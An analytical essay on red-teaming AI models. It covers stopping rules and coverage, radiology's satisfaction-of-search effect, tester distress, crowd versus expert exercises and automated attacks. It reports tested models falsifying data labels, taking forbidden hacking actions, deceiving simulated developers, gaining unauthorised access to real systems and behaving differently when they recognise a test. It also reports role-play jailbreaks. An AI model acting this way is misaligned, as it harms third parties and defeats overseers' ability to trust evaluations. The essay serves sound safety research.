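Suppose a target model has three types of failure, A, B and C. Each attempt has a 10% chance of triggering A, a 2% chance of triggering B and a 0.5% chance of triggering C, and no attempt triggers two at once. An attempt then succeeds 12.5% of the time, so a red teamer who stops at the first success makes eight attempts on average. The failure they find will be A 80% of the time (0.10/0.125), B 16% and C 4%.

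Twenty such people would make about 160 attempts in total and submit 20 reports, about 16 of them on A. The chance that at least one person finds C is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%. If each person made 50 attempts whether or not they succeeded, the chance would be 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%.

The difference comes from the number of attempts. If people who never stop early make 160 attempts in total, their chance of finding C is 1 − 0.995^160, or 55%, practically the same as for the twenty who stop. An organiser could also make up the shortfall by recruiting 125 people who each stop at the first success, since together they would again make about 1,000 attempts and have a more than 99% chance of finding C.

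Recruiting works this well only if attempts are independent, but people tend to start with the same easy ideas. Suppose each person's first ten attempts can trigger only A, still with a 10% chance each, and the original odds apply after that. About 65% of people would succeed within ten attempts and stop before trying anything that could reveal B or C.

| Who searches | Attempts and chance of finding C, if independent | Attempts and chance of finding C, if everyone starts with the same ideas |
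|---|---|---|
| Twenty people who stop at the first success | about 160; 56% | about 186; 24% |
| One person who makes that many attempts | 160; 55% | 186; 59% |
| Twenty people who make 50 attempts each | 1,000; 99% | 1,000; 98% |

Although they make more attempts than before, the twenty people who stop are now less than half as likely to find C, because each works through the same opening ideas. One person making all 186 attempts would go through those ideas only once. Newcomers are therefore a poor substitute for persistence unless they bring their own ideas or know what others have already found.

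### What people did after a first success

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a stereotype that they are less capable than people from the capital's prestigious universities. They tried to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to express that stereotype, and they judged the responses themselves. Sessions lasted a fixed 45 minutes, so anyone who succeeded could keep going.

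They made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to call. That is about four attempts and 2.6 successes per person, so as a group they didn't stop at the first success. Most stopped because the session ended. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and four found it adequate. An attempt took 6.7 exchanges with the chatbot on average and as many as 26. At four attempts per 45 minutes, the 50 attempts per person in the example above would take about nine hours.

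According to the researchers, most participants struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success, making more sophisticated attacks and succeeding more often. One said that they "got the hang of it". This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures from before and after, and the comparison is biased because every attempt before a person's first success is a failure. The success rate will therefore appear to jump from zero even if the person's skill never changes. Comparing everyone's first attempt with everyone's third would be fairer.

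Participants also tended to keep a pattern that had worked and change the details. One person asked the chatbot to play a character in five of their eight attacks, changing the character and setting each time. Seventeen of the 20 participants used role play. They used it in 37 attacks in total, and 70% of those succeeded. Two other strategies succeeded every time, but participants used them only six and nine times, too few to show that they work better than role play.

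Whether this reuse wastes effort depends on what counts as a failure type. The five versions find one failure if the type is a weakness to role play, but they might find several if the types are prejudices about hiring, dating and teamwork. Repeat finds of the same failure still have some use, since statistical stopping rules depend on them.

The researchers sorted the chatbots' harmful behaviour into seven kinds, such as adding prejudices that the user hadn't mentioned or presenting discrimination as a fact of life. They counted 139 instances in 81 responses. But they don't report when each participant first found each kind, so the study can't show whether participants kept finding new kinds after their first success.

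### Measures that end at the first success

Many automated attackers stop at the first success by design, and researchers then measure how soon it came. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents STING, a program that tries to get AI agents to carry out harmful tasks over several turns of conversation. STING draws up a plan and pursues it for up to ten turns. If the plan fails, STING tries another, up to ten in total. As soon as one plan works, it moves on to the next task.

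If S is the number of the first plan that works, the discovery curve is

D(s) = P(S ≤ s)

which is the chance that STING has succeeded by plan s. Talokar and colleagues add up D(1) to D(10) to get a single score between 0 and 10, which they call restricted mean jailbreak discovery. The score is higher when successes come earlier. It can therefore separate two models that the attacker breaks equally often in the end but at different cost.

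Very different results can also produce the same score. The score is 5 if half of the tasks succeed on the first plan and the rest never do, and it is also 5 if every task succeeds on the sixth plan. A developer would want to know which of these happened, so the whole curve is more informative than the score.

STING's score fell only slightly when it had five plans to try instead of ten. The score, out of 100, measured how much of each task the agent carried out, across 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks. It fell from 72.7 to 67.8 for the open model Qwen3-Next and from 34.1 to 29.7 for GPT-5.1. The average drop across five models was 9.4%.

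Successes also came early against newer models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran several attack programs on three Anthropic models. One program developed its attacks over at most three rounds, and the first round produced 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, just over half in each case. These shares are approximate because the totals don't match the paper's counts of confirmed successes, which are 393 and 685.

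If each of the three rounds had the same small chance of success, the first would produce only about a third of the successes. Its share was higher, probably because some goals are easy and succeed at once, which leaves the harder ones for later rounds. Franco concludes that attackers get diminishing returns from further rounds. That may be true, but a search limited to three rounds can't show how many successes would have come after the third.

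There may also be much left to find after an early success. In the example with three failure types, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success but only a 10% chance of finding C. The first success takes eight attempts on average, and finding all three types takes about 210. Rare failures can therefore remain undetected even when the discovery curve has almost leveled off.

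A person who stops after a quick success may leave other harms untested, but STING works through every task on its list. It is more likely to miss a second weakness that leads to the same harm. A developer could learn about these weaknesses by letting STING try a fixed number of further plans after each success and recording how long it takes to find the second and third distinct failure types.

Stopping at the first success is even riskier when that success may be a false alarm. Another of Franco's programs stopped pursuing a goal once its own judge model reported a success. A stricter panel of five judge models later confirmed only 15.5% of the successes reported against Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the rest may have been harmful by a looser standard, but in many cases the program probably stopped searching without finding a real failure.

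### What radiologists miss after a first find

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that after finding one abnormality in an image, they were more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first find satisfied them and they stopped looking. The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that such misses may account for up to a third of certain kinds of error in reading medical images, and that students with no medical training make the same mistake when searching for letters on a screen.

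The effect can be large. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) showed simulated breast images with up to two lesions to 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students, with no time limit per image. Participants found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in an image, but only 29.6% of second lesions when they had already found one. Experience did not significantly change the size of the effect.

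This comparison used matched images, which showed the same lesion in the same tissue with and without another lesion. Matching is necessary because whatever people find second is usually harder to find even on its own. If researchers compared second lesions with all single lesions, they would mistake some of that difficulty for an effect of finding the first. Studies of red teamers would need a similar control, since failures found late in a session are probably harder to trigger.

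Researchers have disputed whether people miss the second target because they stop searching too soon. In an early study of chest X-rays, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, which seemed to refute the idea. But total time includes the time spent examining and reporting the first abnormality.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) separated search time from reporting time. They hid faint faces, some easy to spot and some hard, in photographs of forests and asked 60 people without medical training to find them. Each photograph contained zero, one or two faces. Participants found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of the same faces when an easy one was also present.

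They also gave up sooner after a find. When a hard face appeared alone and they missed it, they searched for 16.5 seconds before moving on. When they found the easy face but missed the hard one, they searched for 12.8 seconds in total. People who tended to search longer after finding an easy face also found more of the hard ones (a correlation of 0.54) and showed a smaller satisfaction-of-search effect (a correlation of −0.32).

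Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the task at a conference. They found 68.5% of hard faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with an easy one. They too stopped sooner after a find, although a programming error kept the researchers from subtracting the time spent reporting it. Hollingworth and colleagues had calculated that they needed 40 people, so the results are weak evidence that radiologists are more affected than other people. But they suggest that professional training in searching images doesn't remove the effect, at least on an unfamiliar task.

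Stopping early is one of three common explanations, each of which corresponds roughly to a different part of the search formula. Someone who stops early makes fewer attempts, which lowers n. Someone who starts looking for more of what they just found pays less attention to other things, which lowers a. Someone whose attention or memory is still occupied with the first find may look at another target without recognising it, which lowers r.

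There is evidence for all three. In the simulated mammograms, students found 36.7% of second lesions when they were the same kind as the first, but only 18.9% when they were a different kind. The experienced participants showed no such difference. In one X-ray study described in Adamo and colleagues' 2021 review, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so more time to search wouldn't necessarily have helped. In laboratory tasks, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it.

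The nearest equivalent in red teaming to removing a target is to block or rule out a method once it has worked, then ask the same person to continue. Organisers could also tell red teamers to expect further failures. In one laboratory study, people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first, although the study showed only a correlation. Neither measure would help much if red teamers were too tired or distracted to recognise the failures they had found. A second person would have to read the transcripts to catch those.

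The analogy is limited because a radiologist can in principle examine a whole image, but nobody can try every prompt. Participants in these experiments searched for at most two targets, usually for less than a minute. They also only had to notice something that was already there, while a red teamer has to cause the failure. Finding an easy face in a forest helps little in finding a hard one, but a red teamer's first success may reveal how the target model works and make the next success easier, as the Korean researchers believed they saw.

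The paper *How did I miss that?* distinguishes satisfaction-of-search errors, in which the missed target is usually of the same type as the one already found, such as a second fracture, from "incidental finding" errors, in which radiologists looking for pneumonia miss a cancer. A red teamer who is assigned to look for stereotypes and overlooks a privacy leak makes a mistake closer to the second kind, which can happen even without an earlier find.

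The evidence from radiology is therefore good reason to suspect that red teamers stop too soon or look for more of the same after a success, but we can't use it to estimate how many failures they miss as a result. An organiser could measure this by randomly assigning red teamers either to stop when they choose or to continue for a fixed number of attempts. Judges who didn't know which group each transcript came from would then count the failure types.

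### Distress and fatigue

Persistent searching can distress red teamers. In the South Korean study, participants rated their distress on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the 45-minute task. The average increase was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect by convention. Negative emotions rose by a similar amount (1.00). Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against their group and thought less well of the group, but their self-esteem as individuals didn't change significantly.

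Five of the 20 reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Screening had already excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, so an exercise without screening might do more harm. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effect of reading offensive text in general.

Success was part of what made the work distressing, because it meant reading an insult to one's own group. One participant felt both pride and hurt, and another felt more relief when an attack failed. Only one participant asked to stop early, although everyone could do so on full pay, and most wanted more time. An organiser therefore can't take a red teamer's willingness to continue as a sign that they are well.

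The researchers suggest that organisers should also treat safe responses as achievements. This might make the work less painful, and it would give red teamers a reason to record failed attempts. Without those records, organisers can't tell areas where the model did well from areas nobody tested.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming can be distressing even though red teamers know they are talking to a machine. It cites an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, although they knew the character wasn't real. The signs were weaker but still present when the character communicated only by text. The paper also cites a study in which red teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. If that is common, the most skilled red teamers may be among the first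 to leave.

Pendse and colleagues base their advice on analogies with other professions. Actors use routines to step out of a role and talk about it afterwards, war photographers watch for their own signs of stress and limit their exposure, and managers of social workers can vary each person's cases. Some of these measures would also change which failures red teamers look for and how long they search. Moving red teamers between projects would spread their attempts over more topics but give them less time to learn each one. Limiting exposure would reduce the number of attempts unless the organiser hired more people. The paper presents no data on how distress or tiredness changes what red teamers find.

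Psychologists have studied a related problem, how attention declines when people spend a long time watching for something rare. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace this research to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In later experiments, air force observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance also dropped after half an hour. Such findings led to limits on how long airport baggage screeners may work without a break.

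People who set their own pace may not have this problem. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England and chose when to rest. Their cancer detection rate didn't fall even after they had examined 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. However, an earlier study of 148 radiologists in Norway found a small decline in detection, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

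One explanation is that the experts became less willing to call something suspicious as the session went on. In breast screening, this spared women unnecessary tests without measurably reducing cancer detection. A similar shift could do more harm in red teaming, where a response that seemed offensive in the first hour might seem normal in the fifth. The red teamer would then report fewer borderline failures, including the subtle ones that organisers recruit in-group red teamers to notice.

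Other evidence suggests that a full day's work has a modest effect. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures before and after a working day. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which a day's work reduced the accuracy of trainees but not of experienced radiologists. *Take a break* found that a rest during a two-hour session of reading breast images made radiologists less tired but didn't significantly change their accuracy.

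None of these studies measures how fatigue affects a red team's coverage. Red teamers have to keep inventing attacks as well as watch for failures, and tiredness may affect their ability to think of new attacks more than their ability to notice failures. The example with three failure types shows why this could matter. Suppose twenty people make 50 independent attempts each, but become a fifth less likely to notice a failure during their last 20. The team's chance of finding C remains about 99%. If tiredness instead makes them stop after 20 attempts, or only reword old attacks from then on, the chance falls to 87%.

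An organiser who wants 50 long attempts from each person should therefore worry less about small lapses of attention than about people quitting or repeating themselves. Spreading the nine hours over several days would let red teamers recover and perhaps return with new ideas. The organiser could also compare how many new failure types people find early and late in each session, to provide the missing evidence on fatigue.

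## What crowds and experts have found in laboratories' exercises

AI developers have rarely, if ever, given a crowd and a group of experts the same model, instructions and time. Comparisons between the two therefore rely on separate exercises, which also used different target models, rules and judges.

### Anthropic's crowd in 2022

Anthropic published its instructions, pay rates and data from an early crowd exercise. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, while Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, without knowing which model they were attacking.

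The instructions let workers decide what counted as harmful. After each message, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, so every attempt had two chances of finding a failure. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4 and counted about 35% of their attacks as successful.

About 50 of the 324 workers made 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each on average. The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. If p_i is worker i's share of the attacks, 1/Σ p_i² is the number of equally active workers who would produce the same concentration. Here it is at most 77, less than a quarter of the actual number. Some workers also reused a template and changed only a word or two, which let them finish more paid conversations in the same time.

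Ganguli and colleagues found that the busiest workers hadn't distorted their main results about which models were hardest to attack. That doesn't mean the attacks covered a wide range of failures, because 600 attacks by one person draw on only that person's ideas. The researchers collected the attacks anonymously, so they also couldn't tell whether workers' backgrounds affected what they tried. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25.

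People often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

One of the main results also depended on who or what rated the attacks. By the workers' own ratings, larger models were neither easier nor harder to attack. By the scores of a model trained on the workers' choices, larger models were harder to attack among those that Anthropic had trained with human feedback. However, Anthropic had trained those models to raise that same score, so the score wasn't an independent check.

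### What the crowd missed

The reviewers also sorted the sample into 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were less common. Many attacks fell under "other", so the list of topics was incomplete. None of the 38,961 attacks tried to get harmful computer code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions, but had kept them loose to encourage creativity.

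Anthropic's staff found another gap when they attacked the models informally. A model trained with human feedback produced offensive material when they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the crowd data Anthropic released contained no role-play attacks of this kind.

Expertise may have helped the staff, but they also knew which model they were attacking. Role play exploited the helpfulness that human feedback had reinforced, and only about a fifth of the crowd's attacks (7,871) were on models with that training. Nearly half were on a single model whose only safety measure was a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

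If each of the 7,871 attacks had independently had a one in a thousand chance of using role play, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.04%. But the attacks weren't independent, so the absence of role play is better evidence that a few dozen busy workers never thought of it than that the idea was rare among people in general. In the later South Korean study, where participants had a card of strategies, most of them used it.

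Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether crowdworkers could judge everything they elicited. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a drug or a weapon may not know whether the explanation is correct. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations, or letting workers flag attacks for experts to assess.

### The public event at DEF CON

The 2023 event at DEF CON had a much larger crowd. Visitors had to choose among the 21 challenges because a 50-minute slot allowed less than two and a half minutes for each. Many chose the one involving a hidden credit card number.

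The list of challenges probably strongly influenced what this crowd tried. It may explain why Weidinger and colleagues found that passwords were a far more common topic in this exercise than in Anthropic's. But people at a security conference are also likely to know more about passwords than the average crowdworker.

Visitors presumably submitted only conversations they thought had worked, yet the judges rejected about half. This suggests that crowds often overestimate their own success, which is a reason for caution about the 35% in Anthropic's exercise, where the attackers rated themselves.

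### How the choice of experts sets the risks

Developers recruit experts by field, so they must choose the fields first. Ahmad and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI decides which areas most need testing and then looks for outsiders who know them. If nobody at the company thinks of an area, the red team will probably have no specialist in it.

Ganguli and colleagues compared their crowd's findings with those of the specialists who tested DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, in 2022. Both groups reported bias, harassment and misinformation, but only the specialists covered copyright and trademarks. The specialists' knowledge may explain the difference, but an image generator may also raise copyright problems more obviously than a chatbot does.

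The failures experts can find also depend on which version of the model they receive. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report published with the model, describes more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases between March and June 2024. In the last phase, according to OpenAI, they held real-time conversations with the model in its phone app, using sound and video. Red teamers limited to text could not have found that the model occasionally imitated a user's voice.

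Experts can also help decide what to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model released in September 2026, describes a two-day workshop the company held with 25 specialists in science and biosecurity. The specialists helped OpenAI work out where an AI model might remove obstacles to making a biological weapon, and which tests would detect this.

The outside testers named in that card worked on biology, cybersecurity, prompt injection and the risk that the model itself would deceive people or exceed its instructions. OpenAI describes its own tests on mental health and the safety of teenagers. Some of these came from difficult conversations with real users, and a test of factual accuracy used conversations that users had flagged as wrong. These conversations help with a problem in earlier exercises, where red teamers and users concentrated on different subjects, but they can't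 reveal harms that users didn't notice or that only a new ability makes possible.

### Who tested the models of 2026

Accounts of recent outside tests vary widely in how much they reveal. This table covers tests of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in the same month.

| Tester | Model | Time and access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | API access over 10 business days | Consistent with Anthropic's view of how much the model speeds up AI research |
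| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Three days, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated tools; length not given | Forbidden attacks in 60 of 499 runs |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Versions with and without safeguards; length not given | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Isolated test systems; length not given | Solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges |
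| Four unnamed companies | GPT-6 Astra | API showing which safeguards blocked an attack; length not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Some of these testers measured dangerous abilities instead of looking for misbehaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used five tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developer intends.

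Readers could easily miss that distinction in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which mentions testing by METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, just before reporting that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's main alignment test. Anthropic ran that test itself, as an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. METR was answering a different question, so its work doesn't support the alignment result.

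Experts did change how OpenAI interpreted some automated scores. In a test of whether the model could help someone evade biosecurity screening, one response was the first SecureBio had seen get full marks from automated scoring. SecureBio's specialists reviewed it and doubted its efficiency and reliability, so it may not work in practice.

### Failures that one set of testers missed

The UK AI Security Institute found a failure that OpenAI's related in-house tests had not revealed. In those tests, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extremely difficult hacking tasks and made it possible to cheat by attacking an off-limits system. Astra never attacked that system, whereas the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of runs.

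AISI also used difficult hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took forbidden actions against simulated outsiders in 12% of runs, such as writing malicious code for someone else's software project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it took such actions in only 2 of 500 runs.

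AISI's test was itself automated, with AI models simulating the tools, so this is not a case of people finding what a program missed. The difference was the scenario, which AISI's staff had based on recent real incidents. The result may not show how Astra would behave in a real situation, because Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation.

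Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a rarer failure by repeating a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of the runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once. A hundred runs were enough to find the same failure in GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them.

The four outside companies combined human expertise with automated methods, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI, however, used its own automated searches to find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits.

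These results don't show that programs beat people, because OpenAI's searches could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, which the outsiders could not. The searches also used a great deal of computing power. One part of the effort took an estimated 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or about 23 years on a single chip, counting only the target model's responses. OpenAI doesn't give a comparable figure for the four companies, or state whether its own finds would have met the criteria it applied to theirs.

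Testers looked for methods that got past OpenAI's rules without making the model much worse at the task. A trick that worked on only a few requests or produced poor answers might not have counted. The four companies' result is therefore good evidence that a powerful, reusable jailbreak was hard to find with their resources, but it shows little about how many lesser failures they saw.

Attacks from contests also succeeded more often than OpenAI's automated ones. Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections from GPT‑Red, OpenAI's attacker model. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The equivalent figure for GPT‑Red would be 3.1% if its 0.21% success rate applied independently to each of 15 attempts.

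That comparison is rough, because the scenarios differed and Gray Swan had selected its attacks. But OpenAI used the same GPT‑Red approach to train Astra to resist attacks, so Astra is likely to do better in tests with GPT‑Red than in tests with attacks from elsewhere. Developers therefore have good reason to keep buying outside attacks even when their own attacker model hardly ever succeeds.

Time and resources may also explain why Irregular, a security company, and OpenAI got different results on hacking ability. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's staff let Astra work with up to 64 helper agents to attack a widely used browser, and after 29 hours it had a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Twelve hours later, Astra had adapted its attack to the public version.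 A shorter test would have missed this ability, and without the experts' check the first success would have been exaggerated.

Sometimes a test triggers a failure and nobody notices. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how the company went back through old test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The company found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The evidence was already in the transcripts, so the problem was r in the search formula, and more attacks wouldn't have helped.

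### When the model recognises a test

Human and automated searches are both less informative when a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had so little time.

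Anthropic measures evaluation awareness from the model's internal activity as well as its words. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

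The size of that effect matters more than the 43%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 43% of the time, regardless of the situation, testers will measure a rate of about 2.9%, which is too low, but they will still find the failure. If it always suspects a test in the situations where it would otherwise misbehave, they will measure zero.

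### Crowds and experts by failure type

The published exercises allow only a rough comparison. The next table sets what crowds reported against what outside specialists and developers' own staff reported.

| Failure type | Crowds | Experts and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice and abuse | Among the commonest topics in Anthropic's 2022 exercise | Also found by DALL·E 2's specialists |
| Leaks of private information | 916 attempts in 2022; over 1,000 successes on one DEF CON challenge | No comparable count |
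| Harm through role play | None in Anthropic's released data | Found informally by Anthropic's staff |
| Copyright | Not found in 2022 | Covered by DALL·E 2's specialists |
| Harmful code and hacking | No attempts to get code in 2022 | A main focus for GPT-6 Astra |
| Help with drugs or weapons | Attempted in 2022, but workers may not have been able to judge the answers | SecureBio tested biological requests and had specialists review a response |
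| Imitating a user's voice | Impossible in a text-only exercise | Found by GPT-4o's red teamers |

Experts look better in this table partly because most of the crowd evidence is from 2022, when the models could do less. The table also has no case in which both groups looked for the same failure under the same conditions and only one found it. Expertise helps most clearly in judging technical answers. The evidence that experts try different things than crowds do is weaker, because developers usually also gave experts different instructions and better access.

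Crowds can still contribute many varied attempts and, judging by Gray Swan's contests, attacks that a developer's own programs haven't produced. An organiser could have a crowd search widely, then pass its technical findings to specialists, much as Ganguli and colleagues proposed. This approach would have missed the role-play attacks because nobody in the crowd had submitted one.

### Closer access for outside evaluators

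OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "blind spots" as one reason to use outside assessors. Three days of access is a short time to find them. In late 2026, both companies began letting some evaluators work internally.

In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

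Evaluators with this kind of access can learn how a developer tests its models, and may notice questions that nobody there has asked. This could improve coverage more than a few extra days with an API. But the agreed scope still limits what evaluators look for, so readers need to know both what it includes and what it leaves out.

### What developers leave out

A system card's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals about coverage. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that the card for Claude Opus 4.5 has 153 pages and the one for GPT-5 has 55, and that the companies used different measures and methods of attack. Readers therefore can't tell from the cards which company searched more widely.

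Reports often omit the most basic detail, which is how much searching was done. OpenAI does not name the four companies that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, or say how many people took part, how many days they spent or how many attempts they made. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether a report of no qualifying jailbreaks is based on a hundred attempts or a million. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 attempts and 0.0003% after a million.

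A second omission is findings below the threshold for reporting. Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. To know the range of failures, a reader would also need the number of less severe ones of each type.

Developers also seldom show where testers looked and found nothing, or how often separate teams found the same failure. The overlap matters because four teams reporting the same weakness means something different from each team reporting a new one. Test dates matter too, because a developer may fix a failure between one team's test and the next. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. To interpret their findings, a reader would need to know which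 version each failure came from and whether anyone retested it.

Readers also need to know who judged the results and who edited the report. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that most of that model's system card is "Claude evaluating Claude". If the judge and the target model share a blind spot, more testing won't reveal it. METR discloses that its work on Opus 5.5 was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This lets readers consider whether Anthropic changed anything important, though it doesn't show that it did.

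Some secrecy is justified because details of a working jailbreak could help attackers, and OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards for that reason. Companies also want to protect their reputations. Ganguli and colleagues released their data anyway, and Weidinger and colleagues later used it to compare its topics with those of other exercises.

Most of the missing information would be of little use to an attacker. For each outside team, a developer could publish the number of people and days, the number of attempts in each area, and the number of failure types found at each level of severity, without describing any attacks.

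## Do automated attacks find failures that people miss?

OpenAI's automated searches had much better access to GPT-6 Astra than the four outside companies that tried to jailbreak it. Researchers have made fairer comparisons by giving people and programs the same tasks, but their results mostly show how many tasks each can complete. A program could complete more tasks than people without finding any failures that people would have missed.

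### People who chose to automate

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The records came from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a player tries to get a protected model to reveal a secret string, either by typing messages by hand or by writing a program to send them.

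Mulla and colleagues counted each person's whole effort on one challenge as a single success or failure. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used a program at some point, compared with 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. Users used programs in 347 cases, about 5% of the total. Manual solutions were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for solutions that used a program. But as the researchers point out, somebody who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes has no reason to write a program.

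The gap in success rates doesn't show that automation caused the extra successes, because users chose whether to automate. Those who wrote attack programs probably knew more about security and were more determined than those who didn't. The median user made only 18 attempts in total, and 41% of users never solved anything.

Automation was also hard to separate from persistence, because the researchers identified it largely by the number of attempts in a session. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a user who gave up after five messages counted as manual. They then trained a classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of attempts, and had two AI models judge the uncertain cases.

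Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would have a 4% chance of at least one success, and a session of 472 would have a 91% chance. Automation has the advantage of making many attempts with little effort. This raises n in the search formula, but it doesn't mean that the program tries anything a person wouldn't.

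In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked on the challenge by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones, so counting them as automated lowered the automated success rate. About half of the successes credited to automation involved some manual work, and in those cases the user may have had the crucial idea before the program repeated it.

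Mulla and colleagues suspected that people automated more often on hard challenges, which could distort the comparison between automated and manual attacks. Their results for each challenge suggest that this had little effect. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users, their success rate would still have been about 48%. Differences in skill and persistence are a more likely explanation for the gap than the choice of challenge.

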